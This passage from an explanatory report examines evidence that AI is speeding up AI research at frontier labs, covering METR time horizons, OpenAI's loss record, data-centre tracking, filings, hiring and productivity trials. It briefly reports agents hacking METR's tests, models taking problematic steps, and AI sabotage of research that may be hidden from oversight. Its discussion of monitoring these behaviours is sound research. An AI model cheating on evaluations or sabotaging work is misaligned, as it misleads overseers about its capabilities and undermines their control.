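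The other theory was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Making six months of progress in two requires a threefold speedup. Redwood's Greenblatt thought AI had made the researchers about 1.6 times as fast, not four times as the staff poll suggested. Because research also needs computing power, Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of less than 2. AI help could therefore explain at most part of the jump, and the relevant uplift was smaller still, because the researchers had built Mythos Preview with the help of weaker models.

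Todd considered luck and a larger training run the most plausible explanations but couldn't rule out the others. He recommended watching whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend, and whether METR's tests gave Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about six hours. He estimated its 50% horizon at about 40 hours, longer than METR's longest task.

The time horizon did not settle the question. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even the 80% horizon can mislead. METR (2026) explained in January that its curve can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task.

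The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models later ruled out a one-time jump as the full explanation. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data fitted a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, both sides in the spring were partly right.

The cause is still disputed. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, nostalgebraist split the public index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of posts on the same forum. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, because the lead passed from one company to the other. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's increase may have the same cause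 as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

This objection is strong because a lab did double its pace without much help from AI. That doesn't show that the second doubling had the same cause, and the data for a single company are sparse. The two explanations imply different curves, however. A new training method should produce one bend and then a straight line, whereas a self-accelerating loop should make the slope keep rising, at least until something slows it.

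### METR's new tests

METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on public models and the skills that matter for speeding up AI research, and adds METR's own index, MCI, to the time horizon. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original test, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

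In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has long argued that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Kinniment and colleagues' full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing professionals on new tasks that take several weeks is expensive, and METR would need several people per task to get a reliable time. Where a computer can't check the answer, experts have to mark it, and they may disagree. Models can also cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the test. METR looks for cheating with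 automated searches and human reviewers, but any cheating they miss makes the model look more capable than it is.

The judgement tasks may be more useful warning signs than the coding tasks, because observers already expect good coding scores whether or not AI research is accelerating itself. If models began to design tests that METR's researchers wanted to use, that would be evidence against the view that human judgement will remain the bottleneck. But while every model fails a test, its scores can't show a trend, so observers can't tell whether models are close to succeeding.

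### Predicting the next word

Labs train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate a model's loss. The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the correct token a 50% chance.

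OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should use loss as a shared measure of progress and base common safety standards on it. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The loss figures here come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them into a typical probability.

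| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Models with slightly different losses can have very different capabilities. Loss also doesn't saturate the way a benchmark can, because a model can almost always predict text a little better.

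Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines joined at a bend. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model shown on the chart. The best fit puts the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before then and 0.156 per year afterward, so it fell about 7.1 times as fast after the bend.

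### Seven times faster than what?

The ratio is so large partly because the first slope is so shallow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, but mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the first line's average pace. Comparing 2026 with that earlier, faster progress would show a much smaller change.

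LessWrong user gw offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have accelerated the research. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its backlog of human ideas and unused computing power in a few large training runs, each lasting three or four months. This would produce a sharp bend at about the right date. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the baseline that any other explanation has to improve on.

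It is hard to tell from loss figures alone whether OpenAI improved its methods or just used more chips. Raschka would like to see the chart of loss over time redrawn with computing power on the horizontal axis. If loss had fallen only because OpenAI used more chips, the new models would lie on the same curve as the old ones. If they lay below it, OpenAI's methods had improved, though the chart wouldn't show whether people or AI had found the improvements.

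The bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions concerns that the code sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the average. He doubts that such problems explain the whole pattern. It would also help to know who wrote the code. If OpenAI's models wrote part of it, later models from the same family might predict it unusually well.

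Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found a similar effect among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose from older to newer models, at about half the rate of the best open models overall. The sevenfold figure is therefore not an acceleration factor for AI capability in general.

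*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's has bent the way OpenAI's loss has. In a note on 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning, a difference that would show up in test scores but not in loss. METR says the note went through less review than its usual research.

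### Using these measures as warnings

Time horizons reach the public late. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, often more, and publishes the result only after the model is public. It also skips some important releases, and in May 2026 it had no horizons for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A lab can calculate loss before reinforcement learning begins, possibly months before release, so loss could give much earlier notice. But OpenAI published its loss record about nine months after the bend that METR found in it. OpenAI chose when to publish, so a rule requiring prompt reporting could remove most of that delay.

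The measures also differ in how easily a company could manipulate them. A company can train a model on material that resembles popular benchmarks, which is easy for one benchmark and harder for several dozen. METR keeps some of its tasks private for this reason. Outsiders can't recalculate OpenAI's loss figures because they don't have the code, so a dishonest company could choose whichever sample gave the most convenient trend. The figures still deserve some trust, since OpenAI published them even though, as Pachocki acknowledges, they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

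That could change if governments or labs adopted limits based on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also expects a limit on pretraining to encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning. If Ivanov's result holds for the leading companies, which he thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

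A bend in any of these measures is stronger evidence that AI has accelerated a lab's research once an observer has ruled out other causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a clear bend would appear at 80% of labs where AI has doubled the pace of research, and at 20% of other labs because they had built a larger model or adopted a new training method. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a bend raises a 10% probability of AI-driven acceleration to about 31%. If the observer first confirmed that the lab had made no unusual increase in computing power and no major change in how it trains models, perhaps only 5% of the other labs would still show a bend, and a bend would raise the probability from 10% to 64%.

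## Traces outside the lab: computing power, money, people and silence

Outsiders can test a model only after a lab releases it, and labs publish internal figures only when they choose to. Other signs depend less on the lab's cooperation, because a lab needs buildings, electricity, investors and staff, which leave traces in permits, accounts, job advertisements and newspapers. Most of these traces are weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, since any fast-growing AI company leaves them. Some still help rule out other explanations for faster research.

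### Computing power and electricity

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how staff find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images. To distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse, they look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits often give the number and size of the generators, because diesel engines pollute the air.

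Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's staff counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The flow of cooling water given in a permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts. The method fails if they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

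On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Coverage has about tripled, so the database's total has grown faster than the world's computing power. Comparing the same sites over time is therefore a better way to look for a building boom than tracking the total.

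Outsiders get more notice of new data centres than of almost anything else a lab does. The centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). A government that wants a second opinion could buy one from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells a data-centre model to private clients, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

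But these methods measure capacity, and a lab can use the same capacity for experiments, training or serving customers. AI companies also rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms, so Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use. If a lab raises the share of its computing power used for research from 30% to 60%, it doubles its computing power for research without putting up a building, and its electricity use may hardly change. Hourly electricity records might help a little, since customers use chatbots more by day than by night. However, a lab can fill the quiet hours with experiments designed by either people or AI.

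Data on a lab's computing capacity can help show whether extra chips explain faster progress, though they can't rule out a speedup from software alone. If a lab's models start improving twice as fast while its computing power grows at the usual rate, extra chips become a less likely cause and AI assistance a more likely one. Observers still need to know which data centres the lab is using.

### Accounts and investors

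A company's accounts cover its computing costs wherever the chips are. On 26 October 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue.

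The ratio gives observers a baseline. If Anthropic moved chips from paying customers to automated research, the ratio would rise because its computing costs would continue while its sales grew more slowly. It would also rise if the company cut its prices, paid for capacity before customers needed it, or trained one very large model in the ordinary way. The figures also arrive late. The public learned in late October about spending from January through June.

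*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic was due to start trading on 19 November and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A listed US company has to publish regular financial reports, have auditors check its annual accounts, and announce certain major events, generally within four business days. It must also describe the main risks to investors, who can sue if its statements mislead them. These rules make it much riskier for a company to publish false information in a filing than in a blog post.

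No standard item in these reports covers how fast a company's research is progressing or how much of it AI does. A company may still disclose something relevant if it counts as a risk to investors. Anthropic did so in November, when it used an amended filing to discuss its own threshold for accelerated research in light of what it expected from future models. Labs that stay private file no such reports, and Alphabet's accounts combine Google DeepMind's costs with those of other operations.

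Private investment is easier to follow but less informative. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Another start-up, Discovery Loop, has backing from Google and plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. The sums are larger for established labs. Broadcom reportedly agreed to lend Anthropic $42 billion for chips, according to a headline in Linford's *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* (October 2026). Investors in self-improvement start-ups evidently think the idea could work, but few of them have seen a large lab's training records, and a lender to Anthropic may only be counting on the company's revenue from customers.

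### Who the labs hire

Self-accelerating research could make a lab hire fewer people or more. If AI does the coding, the lab needs fewer junior engineers. But if human judgement is the bottleneck, a good researcher who directs dozens of AI agents becomes more valuable, and the lab may want to hire as many as it can. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes conditions that fit both possibilities: some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding, but GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

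Headcount is also becoming a poor measure of research effort. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two the leading labs' effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed since. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. An agent's workday may be worth much more or less than a person's, and Pistillo and colleagues complain that each company reports sporadically and by its own metrics.

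The kinds of jobs a lab advertises reveal more than the total number. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated post in Lindsay's Newsletter, sorted the openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that about 40% of those at the first two were in sales. One count can't show a change, but anyone could repeat it each month. Tracking the number of junior research posts would be better than tracking their share, because the share also depends on other hiring. If a lab advertises 60 technical jobs and 40 in sales, and then doubles its sales openings, the technical share falls from 60% to 43% with no change in research hiring. Advertisements are also easy to post and may stay up after the lab has stopped hiring.

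Senior appointments are harder to fake. Axios reported in August that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Her move is good evidence that OpenAI takes the goal seriously, but it doesn't show whether the work is going well, since a lab would want someone like her either way. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar gathering of researchers at Recursive Superintelligence.

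Researchers who have seen several labs from the inside might also reveal something by where they choose to work. Keenable, which compiles web reports automatically, counted 30 publicly reported moves between ten labs from January to 9 September 2026. Ten people left Thinking Machines Lab, including five co-founders who returned to OpenAI. Six senior researchers left Google DeepMind, four of them for Anthropic. Those four may have thought Anthropic had the best internal models, or they may have wanted shares before it went public. The count also leaves out unannounced moves.

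### When the papers stop

The leading AI companies publish less than they used to. In June 2026, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, was encouraging academics to do more openly available research in response.

A general decline like this is weaker evidence than the disappearance of a single subject, which is what Flyorov noticed. An observer of AI labs would therefore want to count each lab's papers by subject. A gap means more if the lab used to publish often on that subject. If papers appear independently of one another, a lab that averages two papers a quarter on training methods will have an empty quarter about one time in seven by chance, while a lab that averages six will have one only about once in 400 quarters.

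Even when luck can't explain a gap, a common innocent cause is that the lab has found something valuable and doesn't want competitors to copy it. For example, Linford (2026) noted in *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* that Anthropic has hidden Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs. A lab would guard a valuable method just as carefully whether people or AI discovered it.

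It would be a stronger sign if a lab stopped publishing on how it automates research but kept publishing on other commercially valuable methods. This is still far from proof, and it appears late because researchers often take months to write up their work. A paper missing this quarter may concern experiments from last winter.

### Faster releases and withheld models

In May 2026, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* observed that design cycles were getting shorter. Anyone can check release dates as soon as a model comes out, but the interval between models is a poor measure of progress. A lab that improves by 15 points a year on some index can release a model every four months with a gain of 5 points, or every two months with a gain of 2.5. Competition alone could push it to the faster schedule.

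Frequent releases could be a sign of acceleration, but so could a lab keeping its best model to itself. If observers count both as evidence, almost anything a lab does will confirm their theory, as happened with the weapons inspections in Iraq. Observers need to decide beforehand which pattern to count. One reasonable choice is to ignore the interval between releases and watch the release gap between a lab's internal and public models.

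Labs sometimes reveal part of the release gap when they announce what an unreleased model has done. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that OpenAI used an internal version of Astra, then its next major model, to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Outsiders can record the date of such an announcement as one by which the model existed and could do that work. Once the company releases the model, the time between the announcement and the release gives a minimum for the release gap. The true gap may be much longer, because the company chooses which achievements to announce and when.

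### What staff say in public

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, puts the number at 1,224, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts it at about 1,337. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, as well as Anthropic's chief executive. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

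The signatories had different access to information. A chief scientist can look up how efficiently the latest model trained, while an engineer in another department may know only what colleagues mention, so the signatures don't amount to a thousand independent observations. The statement said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. It reported no measurement, and someone who thought the pace hadn't changed at all could have signed it. Employees also risked little by signing if their chief executive had signed.

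In September, another group warned that AI might soon make a year's worth of advances in weeks. Its members included the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026). They wanted better government visibility into automated research, mandatory incident reports and ways to pause some AI work. They also said an intelligence explosion was far from certain, and that shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it.

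OpenAI's chief scientist put his name to both warnings, so an observer who has already counted the first should give the second less weight. Both are about what may happen next, so they are better evidence that well-informed people expect acceleration than that it has already happened at a particular lab.

*An AI extinction alarm meets 481 million transcripts* (Linford, 2026) relays a *WIRED* story that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction by 2030. People who leave a company usually give up shares they haven't yet earned, and this company was preparing to go public. The sacrifice suggests that the researcher was sincere, but it doesn't show that the researcher was right or had seen figures that others had not.

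Someone at a large lab is also likely to resign with a public warning sooner or later. Suppose that each of a lab's 3,000 employees has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, and that self-accelerating research triples this chance. At least one would then resign with a warning in 95% of ordinary years and in almost every year of acceleration, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05.

The number of resignations is much more informative. An ordinary lab would average three a year and an accelerating lab nine. If employees decide independently, a year with exactly nine resignations is about 49 times as likely at the accelerating lab, and a year with exactly three is about 15 times as likely at the ordinary one. But friends often leave together, which makes a cluster weaker evidence. A single resignation could still be strong evidence if the person gave a specific figure that others could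 check, but confidentiality agreements and patchy legal protection for whistleblowers discourage such disclosures.

### Leaks and journalism

In October 2026, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented a new report as "a rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI. The weight such a report deserves depends on its sources. Interviews with people who run the experiments are better evidence than interviews with people who have heard about them, and a dated internal document is better than either.

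Journalists have uncovered things that labs did not announce. Axios revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, as Olson recounts. Reuters reported that both companies had sought control over what their outside evaluators publish, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*. This matters for a warning system because a reassuring assessment is weaker evidence if the company could have stopped an alarming one.

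Both stories are about events or negotiations, which a single source can describe. A rate of progress is harder to leak. An employee may truthfully tell a reporter that everything feels faster, but showing that the pace has doubled would require test results for several models and an explanation of how the lab obtained them. Even then, the reporter might not be able to tell whether AI or extra chips caused the change.

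Leaks can appear within days, well before filings or papers, but an anonymous source risks very little by spreading a false one. A competitor, an investor or an unhappy former employee might have a reason to invent one. Specific claims are safer to rely on because outsiders can check them. If a source says that a lab moved half of a certain data centre to automated research in March, customers may remember a shortage that month, and the next accounts should show slower sales.

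### Ranking the signs

The ratings in this table are the author's judgement, not measurements. Each likelihood ratio shows how many times as likely a sign is at a lab where AI has doubled the pace of progress as at a fast-growing lab where it has not. The most useful signs come first. Several signs can share a cause, so readers shouldn't multiply the ratios together.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Delay | Independence from other signs | Cost to fake |
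|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab moves chips from paying customers to research | 4–10 | 1–6 months | Medium: a chip shortage looks similar | High: lost revenue |
| A leak includes dated internal records | 3–8 | Days to months | High if the source is new | Medium: outsiders can check details |
| Many staff resign and make specific claims about the pace | 2–5 | Weeks to months | Low: colleagues influence one another | High for each person |
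| The release gap grows over several models | 2–3 | Months, until the lab reveals when internal use began | Medium: safety concerns also delay releases | Medium: a token release can hide it |
| Papers on automated research stop while others continue | 1.5–3 | 6–12 months | Medium: secrecy also affects releases | Low: the lab can simply stop publishing |
| Junior research hiring falls while the lab grows | 1.5–2 | 3–6 months | Medium: other firms may be cutting too | Low for advertisements, higher for payroll |
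| Staff or scientists sign a collective warning | 1.1–1.5 | Days after publication | Low: the same people sign several | Low |
| Models come out at shorter intervals | 1.1–1.3 | None | Low: competition affects every lab | Low |
| Total spending or investment rises | About 1.1 | 1–4 months for accounts | Low: customer demand drives most of it | High in filings, low in press reports |
| Data-centre capacity grows | About 1, but useful for checking whether extra chips explain a faster pace | Visible a year or more before operation | High: satellite images don't depend on the lab | Very high |

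## What could be measured inside a lab

Labs already hold much of the data that outsiders try to infer from job advertisements and cooling towers. In March 2026, GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, published *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues), which proposed 14 metrics that a lab could track. They cover how much research AI does, the speed of progress, and oversight, which means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it.

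### Fourteen metrics

The table groups the metrics by how a lab would collect them. The last two columns give Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible each one is and how sensitive the results would be.

| Source | What the lab would measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Experiments | AI alone, people alone, and both together on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
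| Experiments | Share of planted sabotage attempts that the lab's oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Misaligned behaviour in tests, such as sabotage or cheating | High | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | High | Low |
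| Surveys | AI's role in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI-made work, by how closely people reviewed it | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
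| Organisation | How computing power is split between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisation | Computing as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues expect labs to publish good test scores and survey results willingly, because these help with marketing and hiring, though labs may leave out weak results. For sensitive metrics, they suggest sharing results only with outside auditors or key government officials, but they don't divide the list strictly into public and secret metrics. They name four promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals: AI's role in major decisions, subversion attempts, the split of computing power, and computing's share of research spending.

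Test scores and staff estimates are the least sensitive metrics on the list for a lab to disclose, so the public is likely to see them. They are also the least informative, because neither shows how much of a lab's research AI has taken over.

### Where the research money goes

The simplest organisational metric is computing's share of research spending, which economists would call the capital share. The lab divides what it spends on computing for research by everything it spends on research, including salaries. If AI agents take over work from people, the share should rise, because agents run on chips. The lab's accountants already have most of the figures.

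A lab that spends $3 billion on research computing and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget and hires nobody, the share rises to 86%. But the share would rise just as much if the lab spent the extra money on one training run that people had designed. Cheaper chips or a bidding war for star researchers would lower the share, even if automation was increasing.

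The percentage also becomes hard to interpret near 100%. A rise of only five points, from 90% to 95%, means that spending on computing has gone from $9 to $19 for every dollar of other research spending. A lab could avoid this problem by also reporting the ratio of the two.

Data on how the lab splits its computing power would help explain a rise. The most relevant category is internal inference, which means running finished models for the lab's own staff, for example as coding agents. If internal use triples while customer use rises by a tenth, the lab is probably delegating more of its work to AI, whereas if both triple, the company may just have grown. Chan and colleagues caution that more efficient software can hide such a shift, because the same agents then need fewer chips. Comparisons between labs would also be unreliable if they sort their computing into different categories.

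### How researchers spend their time

Chan and colleagues suggest software that monitors a researcher's screen and uses AI to classify what she is doing. The categories would include writing code, designing experiments, reading papers, instructing AI systems and checking their output. The lab would report the average and median share of time researchers spend on each. A large shift from doing research directly to managing AI would be strong evidence of automation.

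Screen-recording software would miss an idea that came to someone on a walk, and it couldn't distinguish an hour of hard concentration from an easy one. How researchers spend their time might also shift because the company had changed its priorities. Privacy may be the larger obstacle, since few people want their employer to record their screens. Reporting only totals for large groups would help protect privacy and would reveal less about the lab's strategy.

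### Whether oversight keeps up

The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A lab could track it most directly by taking a random sample of AI-made work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and looking for defects later. For each item, the lab would record whether a person had reviewed it, how carefully, how serious any defects were, and when someone found them.

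The defect rate alone could be misleading. Imagine a lab that merges 1,000 AI-written code changes a week, 5% of them defective, and has people review every one. A year later it merges 8,000 a week and only 3% are defective, but the reviewers can check only 2,000. The AI has become more reliable, yet 6,000 changes a week are now merged without review, including about 180 with defects.

Automated review could close part of this gap. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and an automated reviewer checks proposed changes. When the company ran that reviewer on its past code, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

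Ordinary defects are easier to count than deliberate subversion, because an AI system that sabotages an experiment may also hide what it did. To help estimate how much sabotage it misses, a lab can instruct a model to sabotage test projects and measure how many attempts its oversight catches. If it catches half, ten recorded incidents of real sabotage might mean that about twenty took place. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as test attempts, which may be too optimistic.

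### Developers who thought they were faster

Labs have published little of this data. They have been more willing to publish staff estimates and counts of code, which are the easiest numbers to collect but are easy to misread.

The best evidence on self-estimates comes from a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid $150 an hour to 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, which had more than a million lines of code.

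Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

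Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, but the developers were wrong about how AI affected those times. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

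Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the slowdown. People who know a huge project in detail have less to gain from a tool that lacks that knowledge, and the same tools might well have helped with a small new program.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the raw results suggested a speedup. AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero change.

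METR thinks these figures are probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although the lower pay of $50 an hour also put some off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

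In its progress report for that winter, METR concluded that recent models materially speed up developers. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025 and is not reliable evidence about the agents that labs use now. The gap between believed and measured speedup may still matter, because it isn't clear that people have become better at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI.

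METR is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed task or having each person work entirely with or entirely without AI. METR (2026) also used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each task in 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit and believes the true gains were substantially lower.

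Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so outsiders can make such estimates too. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than an experienced developer could have in 24 hours without AI. Estimating the work behind a change is better than counting its lines, but it doesn't show whether the change was worth making.

### Faster work or more valuable work

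In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so counting it as four years of labour saved would overstate its value.

METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026, and tried to separate how much faster they worked with AI from how much more valuable their work became. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about the change in value in three different ways, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

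Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was far from random, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

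METR recommends that labs ask about value, define the question carefully and survey enough people. It prefers that labs ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the individuals themselves. In a separate review, METR (2026) judged that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

### Eight times as much code

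A count of merged code doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it can rise without a gain in productivity. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines for the same expected amount of work and took longer. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer therefore doesn't by itself show an eightfold increase in productivity.

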